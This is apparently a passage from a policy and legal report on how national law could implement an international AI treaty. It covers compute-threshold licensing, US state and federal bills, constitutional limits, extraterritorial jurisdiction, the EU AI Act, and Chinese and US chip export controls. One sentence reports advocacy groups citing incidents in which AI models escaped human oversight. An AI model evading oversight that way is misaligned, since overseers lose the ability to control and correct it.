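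A national law would have to protect whistleblowers, because employees can reveal violations that cameras can't detect. The treaty body could not stop an employer from dismissing an employee or suing them in a domestic court. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a non-disclosure agreement could not prevent an employee from reporting a violation, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

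The proposals have less to say about punishment. Scher and colleagues would require each country to give an agency the power to penalise restricted research. Penalties would have to be proportionate to the violation and severe enough to deter it, but national law would set the amounts. Belfield says laboratories and data centres might face sanctions depending on how culpable they were. He also suggests stopping a company that refuses oversight from accumulating advanced chips, a penalty that doesn't depend on a trial. This could work well against a developer that needs each new generation of chips, but much less well against one that already has enough.

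Finally, the law must cover conduct spread over several countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each government responsible for the part that happens on its territory. Investigators would need authority to combine the evidence, since each part might look harmless by itself.

### A licence for runs above 10^26 FLOP

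Suppose a treaty requires a licence for any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed, would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds to do that much work. Finishing the run in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would take about 29,000 of these chips, which would cost about $900 million at the 2025 price.

If a developer rents the chips from a cloud provider, three companies should appear in the government's files. The developer applies for the licence, the cloud provider declares the data centre and reports that one customer is using 29,000 chips, and the chip seller's records show where the hardware went. A developer that lied about the size of its run would need the provider to lie too, or would have to hide the job by splitting it among several accounts.

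The electricity company would see a demand of roughly 40 megawatts, and dozens or hundreds of staff would know about the project. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A cluster of 29,000 would be hard to hide from a competent government, but the authority would still need usage records to learn what the chips were doing.

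The threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, a developer could match the original 10^26 model with far fewer chips, assuming the same chip speed and a 100-day run.

| Years after the law takes effect | FLOP needed for the same ability | Chips needed |
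|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 120 |

Within a year, the developer would no longer need a licence to build a model of that ability. Within three years, its cluster would be small enough that intelligence services might miss it. The trend is an average over past years, and progress could slow down or jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Faster chips would shrink the cluster further but wouldn't change the FLOP count.

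Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could lower the threshold immediately in urgent cases, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

A developer could also split the run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. Six such sites would be enough here, and if the law required registration only above 10,000 chips, none of them would appear on the register, even though the whole run needed a licence. The later draft by Scher and colleagues addresses this by treating chips as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they are networked to do a job together, but inspectors would still have to discover the connection.

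Splitting a run over time is easier. One company could stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and sell the model to another, which adds 2 × 10^25. The finished model would have taken 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train, even though neither company used 10^26 itself. The law should count all the compute used to train a model, including any used by an earlier owner. If the companies were in different countries, the two licensing offices would also have to compare their files.

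### What exists in the United States

American law has some of these parts, but none of it implements a treaty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning towards it. It is mainly a disclosure law. All developers above the threshold must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects whistleblowers and allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

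Both laws set a high threshold for catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, they count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident would cause the deaths, injuries or damage. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither law requires permission to train or release a model.

California's legislature had earlier passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and set up a state board to oversee them (*SB 53 APCP Analysis*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills then shifted towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

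*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that go further than the state laws. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Published safety plans, incident reports | No |
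| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 2027 | Published safety plans, faster incident reports | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed, revised since July | Checks by independent organisations, no binding federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before release, checks by independent organisations | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government safety standards, government testers inside companies | Yes |

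The FRONTIER Act contains much of the administrative structure that a treaty would need. The July version would provide for an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, register developers, receive incident reports and license the outside verifiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation notes that this version allowed the government to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment.

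The MONITOR Act comes closest to a licensing law, but it licenses the release of models, not their training. A developer could train a model above the treaty's limit and break no rule until it asked to sell the model. This would defeat a treaty meant to prevent such models from existing, since someone could steal the model or the developer could use it internally. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A statute would make that approach harder for a later president to drop.

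The SAFE AI Act would deal with more of this problem. Its testers would examine models before internal use as well as before release. It would also let CAISI require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Compute is an input, so CAISI could perhaps use this power to apply a treaty's cap on training without another act of Congress. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

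Hashim and colleagues do not mention a national chip register or duties to cooperate with foreign inspectors in any of the three. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 5616, would have put frontier models, chips and rented cloud computing under a single AI Safety Review Office, but expired with that Congress in January 2025. In the same month, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had told companies to report large training runs and computing clusters. If the United States joined a treaty like either draft, it would need new legislation for most of the hardware provisions.

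Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders in September that voluntary transparency would not be enough without binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They based this partly on incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight. Those incidents are a good reason to want outside testing, but they don't show which licensing threshold would have prevented them.

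### Free speech

A licence for a training run restricts what a company does with its machines, and American courts would probably treat it much like other safety regulation. A ban on research is far more vulnerable to legal challenge. Scher and colleagues would prohibit some work on better training methods and more efficient chips, and forbid governments to assist that work by funding, teaching or publishing. A country might have to make it a crime to publish certain scientific papers in order to enforce such a ban.

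The First Amendment makes it very hard for the US government to stop a publication in advance. The main precedent for doing so is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order barring a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The order lasted about six months, and the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this secrecy rule is constitutional.

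In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment also covers computer source code. The government can still regulate what code does. It is less clear whether a file of trained parameters is speech, since people run it and hardly anyone could read it.

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on compute cannot last if algorithms keep improving, and that the ban would not cover research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. They would begin with funding and publication because they think most researchers want to obey the law. They also point to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits to genetic engineering. Those limits were voluntary, so the conference is weak support for a criminal ban.

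Belfield's plan largely avoids the constitutional problem because it regulates large training runs and chips. But its threshold would become steadily less effective as algorithms improve, and he concedes that significant improvements would weaken the case for his approach. A first American statute would be safer if it did not restrict publication and lowered the threshold regularly. This would gain some years but would not support the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues want.

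Companies can also object to disclosure rules on free speech grounds, because the US Constitution limits the government's power to make them speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably exceeded that limit by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech and disinformation. A duty to report the number of chips or a serious accident should be easier to defend, because the company would have to state facts but not take a position on a political controversy.

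### Limits on inspection

The Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes, so American inspectors usually need the owner's consent or a warrant. Scher and colleagues point out that two resident inspectors work at each American nuclear power plant and that slaughterhouses can't operate without federal meat inspectors. Those precedents show that private businesses can operate under continuous inspection, but courts might not extend them to data centres. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to add hotels to the only four industries it said it had recognised as so closely regulated that their owners could not expect privacy from routine searches: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards.

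An AI law could let inspectors enter private sites with administrative warrants. A judge can issue one when a site is due for inspection under a neutral plan, even without evidence that the owner has broken the law. The Senate required such warrants for routine inspections when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. If an American company refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection, it must get a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause.

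That compromise would be hard to reconcile with Scher and colleagues' draft, which gives a government 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site. A foreign government's tip might not satisfy an American judge, particularly if the source were secret. If the judge refused entry, the United States would breach the treaty by following its own Constitution. Negotiators could avoid this by allowing more time, or by accepting other evidence when a court refuses entry. Routine inspections of licensed data centres should cause less trouble, since the developer could agree to them when applying for its licence.

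### Cost to small firms

Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over much more revenue than their smaller competitors can, so a licensing law could protect them from competition. Belfield answers that only a few companies can afford a frontier run, that they do one or two a year, and that paperwork would be a small fraction of the cost. This is persuasive for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $200 million if the company rented 29,000 chips for 100 days at $3 per chip per hour. A company with that much to spend can pay for a risk assessment.

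This argument is much less persuasive for Scher and colleagues' lower limit. By their figures, 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, for less than $10,000 at the same price. A university group or small start-up that slightly exceeded the limit would have to submit its code and data and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to visit. The delay could easily cost more than the run. Their draft allows the technical body to exempt activities it considers safe, and small developers would depend heavily on how quickly the body used that power.

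Lawmakers often also try to spare small firms with a revenue test. The FRONTIER Act's duties vary with a developer's size, and one of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier federal draft covered frontier developers only if their revenue exceeded $50 million. A revenue test like this would leave a serious gap in a law that implemented a treaty. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling a product. A developer like that could pay for a training run above 10^26 FLOP and still fall below the revenue limit. It would be safer to base exemptions on compute and provide government help to small developers that need a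 licence.

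## When may a state apply its AI rules to conduct abroad?

A licensing law works best when the developer, its staff and its data centre are all in one country. Often they won't be, and the government will want to apply its law to conduct, people or goods outside its territory. Lawyers call this extraterritorial jurisdiction, and it involves three separate powers: making law for conduct abroad, judging that conduct in court, and enforcing the law by arresting people, searching premises or seizing property. States have considerable freedom to legislate and to hold trials at home, but their officials may act in another country only if that country consents.

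Congress could make it a crime for an American to train an unlicensed model in Malaysia, and an American court could try that person when they came home. But FBI agents could not enter the Malaysian data centre and switch off the machines unless Malaysia agreed.

The law is less clear on what officials may do remotely. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded a password as one of them typed it, and used it to copy files from their servers in Russia. An American judge admitted the evidence, but Russia's security service charged an FBI agent with hacking. States still disagree about whether remotely copying data stored abroad counts as enforcing the law on foreign territory. An agency that tried to obtain a foreign developer's training logs this way would face the same dispute.

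### The Lotus case

The leading case on jurisdiction arose from a collision on the high seas. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer Lotus cut a Turkish coal ship in two, killing eight Turks. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a court there sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France argued that only its own courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

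The court decided for Turkey in 1927. In *The Case of the SS "Lotus"*, it held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless some rule permits it. Turkey had not done so, because it arrested Demons in its own port. The court also held that a state may try someone at home for acts abroad unless a rule forbids it, and it found no such rule. The collision had taken effect on the Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish territory.

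The part of the ruling that favours wide jurisdiction is weak authority today. The judges split six to six, according to *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore*, and the court's president decided the case with a casting vote. In 1958 governments reversed the result for collisions by agreeing that only the ship's flag state or the officer's own country may prosecute. Most lawyers now think a state needs a recognised connection to conduct abroad before legislating on it. The ruling's ban on a state enforcing its laws in another country remains much stronger authority.

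### The recognised connections

The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, which the American Law Institute published in 1987, lists the main grounds on which international law allows a state to regulate conduct. A state may regulate conduct that takes place wholly or in substantial part on its territory. It may regulate its nationals wherever they are. It may also regulate conduct abroad that has, or is intended to have, a substantial effect at home. Under the protective principle, it may punish foreigners for acts abroad, such as spying or counterfeiting its currency, that are directed against its security or a few other vital interests. Under universal jurisdiction, any state may try certain crimes, including piracy, genocide and war crimes, wherever they happened.

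Effects within a state's territory are probably the most useful connection for AI and the most disputed, because a model on the internet can have effects everywhere. American courts have relied on effects since 1945, when an appeals court held that US antitrust law could cover foreign companies' agreements abroad to restrict aluminium imports. In a 2017 case about the American chip maker Intel, the EU's highest court accepted a similar test for conduct that would foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the EU.

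The Restatement adds that a state with one of these connections should still not legislate if doing so would be unreasonable. Reasonableness depends on factors such as the strength of the connection, what the people concerned could expect, and how much another state's interests would suffer. The Institute presented this balancing as a rule of international law but retreated from that position in its 2018 revision, mainly because few states had balanced interests this way out of a sense of legal duty. The revised text requires a genuine connection and treats most further restraint as courtesy.

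The US Supreme Court has also given reasonableness a limited role. In *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993), it allowed antitrust claims against London reinsurers whose conduct was legal in Britain, because British law did not require them to do what American law forbade. In *Empagran* (2004), it rejected claims by foreign vitamin buyers harmed by price-fixing outside the United States, and said that courts should read ambiguous statutes to avoid unreasonable interference with other countries. A developer could invoke that rule against an ambiguous AI statute, but would have little chance against one that plainly covered training abroad.

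### One firm and four states

Suppose a firm is registered in state A and has a parent company in state B. The firm trains a model without a licence in a rented data centre in state C, then sells access to users in state D. All four states have laws against unlicensed training, but no treaty connects them.

| State | Connection | Which rules it may make | What it can do in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
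| A | The firm's nationality | A ban on training anywhere | Fine or dissolve the firm; prosecute directors who live there |
| B | The parent's nationality | Rules for the parent and B's citizens; its claim over the firm itself is disputed | Order the parent to stop paying; freeze its assets; prosecute its executives |
| C | The training happens there | A ban on training there by anyone | Search the data centre, seize the machines, cut the power |
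| D | The sales and any harm happen there | Conditions on selling the model; its claim over training alone is doubtful | Block the service; fine the firm and take any assets it has there |

State A may have the clearest right to regulate the firm but very little power over it. If the firm has only a registered address there, A can dissolve it, but the same people can register another firm elsewhere.

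State B may control the money and the executives, but the firm is foreign. In the *Barcelona Traction* case (1970), the International Court of Justice held that a company registered in Canada was Canadian, even though most of its shareholders were Belgian. That ruling was about which government may bring a claim on a company's behalf, but states often rely on the same idea when they object to foreign regulation.

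They objected strongly in 1982, when the Reagan administration banned foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, stopped a delivery to a French customer, who sued in The Hague. The court ordered Sensor to deliver. It rejected nationality as a basis for applying the ban because Sensor was Dutch, and it found neither a threat to American security that the protective principle would cover nor a direct effect in the United States. The administration lifted the ban that November. B would therefore be on safer ground if it forbade the parent to fund unlicensed training than if it gave orders directly to the firm.

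State C can physically stop the run without anyone's permission. But it may not know what a tenant is doing with rented machines, and it may be reluctant to act because the data centre brings it taxes and investment.

State D can make compliance a condition of access to its customers. If the firm has no assets in D and won't pay a fine, D will struggle to collect it, because courts elsewhere normally refuse to enforce foreign penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". D also gets most of its leverage after the firm has trained the model, which is too late to prevent training that a treaty bans.

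The two remaining connections add little. Any state, including a fifth state with no other link to the firm, might claim that the model threatened its vital interests. That claim would be plausible if the firm had built a hacking tool to use against the state's government, but weak if the firm was trying to sell a chatbot, since the training would not be directed against anyone. Universal jurisdiction does not apply because unlicensed training is not an international crime.

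A state that supplies the chips may have more practical power than D. The United States already applies its export rules to chips after they have left the country, though those rules do not enforce a treaty.

### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

The EU regulates AI mainly from the position of state D. According to the law firm Cooley, the AI Act applies to companies anywhere that place AI on the EU market or whose AI outputs are used in the EU. Because the Act covers outputs, companies cannot avoid it by moving their computers outside the EU. If a French bank sent loan applications to a contractor in India and used the scores from the contractor's model, the Act would cover the contractor even if it had no office or server in Europe.

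The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which, like those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. Developers must document how they trained and tested these models. If a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, and the developer must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply wherever the training took place, so the EU influences training abroad without forbidding it. For copyright, the Act's preamble explicitly states that a developer that sells in the EU needs a policy to comply with EU law, whichever country it trained the model in.

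A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before putting a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Office why. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The representative gives the Commission a contact within its own territory, but the Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the developer, whose money may be outside the EU.

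The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require the developer to reduce risks, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also lets it restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal as a last resort.

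The maximum fine depends on the company's turnover. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €300 million, while a start-up with no revenue could owe at most €15 million. That is less than a tenth of the roughly $200 million that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost in rented chips. The threat of losing European customers also would not deter a start-up without any.

A last-minute amendment left the August date in place. The EU published the amendment on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect three days later. It postponed other parts of the Act, notably the duties for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. It also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and for AI systems inside the largest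 online platforms and search engines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A foreign developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model therefore deals mainly with the AI Office rather than with 27 national regulators.

### China's draft export controls

China's latest proposal would restrict what suppliers can export. On 16 October 2026 the government published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on the country's most sensitive data. The ban would also cover AI agents that serve national defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure.

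Whether a restricted model needs an export licence depends mainly on where it runs. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese developer would need a licence to copy a restricted model to a data centre in Brazil, but not to keep it on servers in China and sell answers to Brazilian users. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Future open-source exports would get simplified licensing, as would Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad.

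Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day it appeared. By 22 October, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster and cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

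China has a strong legal basis for these rules, because the export begins on its territory and the exporter is usually a Chinese company. But the rules have practical gaps. Once a developer has released a model openly, export officials have little left to control. If a Chinese-owned firm trained a model abroad, as in the four-state example, the finished model would never cross China's border, though the code and know-how behind it might. The draft also exempts online access, so it would not stop a foreign customer from misusing a dangerous model that stayed on Chinese servers. The draft would be useful under a treaty against the spread of model files, but would need additions under a treaty against dangerous uses.

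### When governments fight back

A government that objects to another state applying its laws abroad can forbid its own companies to comply with them. The EU did this in 1996 with its blocking statute, a response to American sanctions on foreign companies that dealt with Cuba, Iran or Libya. European companies may not comply with the listed American laws unless the Commission authorises it, European courts may not enforce judgments based on those laws, and companies can sue to recover losses the laws cause them. The United States has similarly forbidden American companies since 1977 to join the Arab League's boycott of Israel.

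The EU extended its statute in 2018, when President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions. Many large European companies left Iran anyway because they did not want to risk losing the American market. Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States, cancelled its contracts with the German branch of an Iranian bank, and the bank sued. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that the statute bound the company even without an order from any authority. But it also told the German courts to consider whether undoing the cancellation would cost the company disproportionately. Although the bank could rely on the statute in court, the statute gave other companies little reason to stay in Iran.

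China has a stronger system. Under its commerce ministry's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021), Chinese companies must report foreign measures that stop them from trading normally with third countries. The ministry can then forbid anyone to comply with them. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it issued its first such order on 2 May 2026, against American sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of dealing in Iranian oil.

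In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added a broader regulation, Decree 835. It covers all "improper" foreign jurisdiction, including demands for information. Officials must consider, among other things, whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign country. Once they identify a measure as improper, nobody may help carry it out. The government can freeze assets, refuse visas and restrict trade for foreigners who promote such a measure. In *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), Deming Zhao and Sitao Zhu of the Chinese law firm Global Law Office note that article 4 of the decree also asserts China's own authority over conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection with China.

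The justice ministry has twice used the decree against the EU, both times over investigations into foreign subsidies. The case of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, is the more instructive one for AI. In April 2024 EU officials searched its Dutch and Polish offices and demanded emails, many of them stored on servers in China. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* reports that EU courts rejected the company's argument that Chinese law prevented it from handing them over. On 15 May 2026 the ministry forbade anyone to assist the investigation. In August it issued a similar order over an inquiry into JD.com, an online retailer (Reuters, *China orders entities not to assist EU's JD.com probe*).

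Nuctech now risks EU penalties if it withholds the emails, but handing them over would break Chinese law. Chinese law partly eases this conflict by letting a company ask the government for permission to comply with the foreign demand. Zhao and Zhu write that a company that complies without permission normally faces administrative penalties only if it then defies an order addressed to it, though anyone in China whom it harms can sue. European and American courts give companies less help. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that Aérospatiale, a French aircraft maker, could not refuse to produce documents simply because a French statute made it a crime to disclose them.

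A Chinese AI developer could easily end up in the same position. The Commission might ask for its training records, and the justice ministry might forbid it to provide them. According to Geopolitechs, the Commission has responded to missing evidence in subsidy cases by assuming the worst. It might similarly treat an undocumented model as too risky to sell. That would protect European users, but other governments would still not know what the developer had trained or how, which they would need to know to verify compliance with a treaty.

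### Consent in advance

A treaty could prevent much of this conflict, because a government that has agreed to a measure has little ground to object when another party uses it. Article 15 of China's 2021 rules, for example, exempts foreign measures "provided for in treaties or international agreements to which China is a party". Under Decree 835, officials are to consider whether a measure violates international law, which would be hard to claim about a power that China had accepted. When the commerce ministry issued its order in May, it also said that the order did not affect China's international obligations.

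The exemption covers only what the treaty's text provides for. If a treaty let parties inspect training runs above 10^26 FLOP and the EU demanded records of a smaller one, China could say that the treaty did not provide for this and issue a blocking order. China's own ministries would be the first to decide whether the exemption applied. Negotiators would need to specify who may demand which records, from whom and for what purpose, because a general promise to cooperate would leave most of the present disputes unresolved.

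Extradite-or-prosecute clauses show how such consent can work for criminal cases. Under the 1984 Convention against Torture, a party that finds a suspected torturer on its territory must either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors, even if he is a foreigner who acted abroad. Treaties on aircraft hijacking and sabotage have similar clauses, but the Chemical Weapons Convention does not. An AI treaty with such a clause could stop an executive from escaping trial by moving to another party's territory. It would also require the parties to create matching offences. This would remove a common obstacle to extradition, since most countries extradite people only for conduct that is a crime under both countries' laws.

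Treaty clauses that require a state to extradite or prosecute a suspect can take a long time to work. Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, fled to Senegal in 1990. Belgium sought his extradition under the Torture Convention in 2005, but Senegal neither extradited nor tried him. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Senegal had broken the treaty and must prosecute him without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016, 26 years after he arrived. In an AI case, the model in question would be long obsolete after even a fraction of that time.

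A government can also offer to hold a trial that other states would not trust. After the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killed 270 people in 1988, Britain and the United States accused two Libyan agents. Libya replied that the 1971 treaty on aircraft sabotage entitled it to prosecute them itself. Britain and the United States did not trust it to do so honestly, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions until Libya surrendered the men in 1999. A state that depended on one large AI developer might be similarly tempted to run a lenient investigation of its executives. No country can extradite a company, so the treaty would need other measures against the firm itself, such as mutual recognition of fines.

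Parties can even consent in advance to another state's officials enforcing rules within their jurisdiction, though they rarely do. In 2004 Liberia, whose flag many merchant ships fly, agreed that the United States could ask to board any Liberian ship on the high seas that it suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. If Liberia does not answer within two hours, the United States may treat the silence as permission. Scher and colleagues' rule that inspectors must be able to enter a suspected site within 24 hours would require a larger concession, because a data centre stands on a state's own soil. Governments have been much more cautious about allowing enforcement on their territory. The 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime lets police in one party copy private data stored in another without asking its government, but only if someone entitled to disclose the data consents. Russia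 cited even this limited permission as a reason not to join.

If all four states in the example joined an AI treaty, C would have a duty to stop the run, A and B would have to hand over records and either hand over suspects or prosecute them, and D could close its market without another member issuing a blocking order in response. More than one state could still prosecute the same executives, so the treaty should require those states to consult on which goes first. If C stayed out, the others could still act against the owners, the company and its sales, but none of them could lawfully enter the data centre.

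## How do existing rules reach foreign chip buyers and cloud customers?

A government that supplies AI chips can have more power over a foreign developer than one that only objects to what the developer does. The United States has used that power since October 2022 through export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these controls. The controls now affect chip factories in Taiwan, data centres in Asia and the Chinese companies that rent machines there. They enforce no treaty, so they mainly show what a dominant supplier can do unilaterally.

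### Control that stays with the chip

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority over exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within a foreign country. A reseller in Dubai therefore needs a BIS licence to send American-made AI chips to Shanghai, even if no American takes part in the sale.

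Most advanced AI chips are made outside the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. BIS covers these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to a chip made abroad if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the factory used major equipment that is itself such a product. Nearly every advanced AI chip meets this test because nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines. Each version of the rule also specifies which chips and which destinations or customers it covers. The version for advanced AI chips now applies to every destination, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

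The rule dates from 1959 but mattered little to chip makers until 2020, when BIS used it against Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. TSMC, which is Taiwanese, stopped shipping to Huawei that September because it could not run its factories without American suppliers. Huawei had been its second-largest customer, providing about 14 per cent of its revenue in 2019. In October 2023 BIS placed similar restrictions on two Chinese developers of AI chips and their subsidiaries. Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, have since needed a licence to supply them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

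A foundry may not know who is behind an order. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made. BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips. A foundry can overcome the presumption in a few ways, for instance if BIS has approved the chip's designer. Checking at the foundry is efficient because a handful of foundries make all the advanced chips that thousands of resellers and data centres later handle.

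These rules have a weaker basis in law than in practice. The recognised grounds for regulating conduct abroad are territory, nationality, effects and security, and none of them obviously covers a Taiwanese chip on its way to Malaysia. During the 1982 pipeline dispute, the European Community told the United States that goods and technology have no nationality. The United States can answer that advanced chips in the wrong hands threaten its security, which is more convincing when the buyer is a weapons laboratory than when it is an online shop. Some allies have avoided the dispute by adopting their own controls. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted shipments from a group of countries that included Japan and the Netherlands, which both had their own controls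 on such equipment.

### Control that depends on the customer's headquarters

The October 2022 rules depended mainly on a chip's destination, so a Chinese company could buy chips for a subsidiary in another country and use them there. BIS closed this route on 17 November 2023 with the headquarters rule. A seller now needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer is located. The embargo list covers more than 20 countries, including China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

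In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send the most advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies, and limited how many chips most other countries could buy. It also introduced controls on the parameters of closed AI models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce it.

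For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters rule into its own worldwide licence requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters could reasonably ask whether they still needed a licence to sell these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS said in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they did, because the headquarters rule was older than the Diffusion Rule and the announcement had not suspended it. An exporter that had read the announcement differently may have been breaking the law for a year. BIS added that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations did not have to stop using chips they already had.

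The headquarters rule also depends on where a company is based, which can change. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A company that moves like this may keep the same staff and investors, but the headquarters rule no longer applies if its ultimate parent is no longer in China.

### Renting moves no goods

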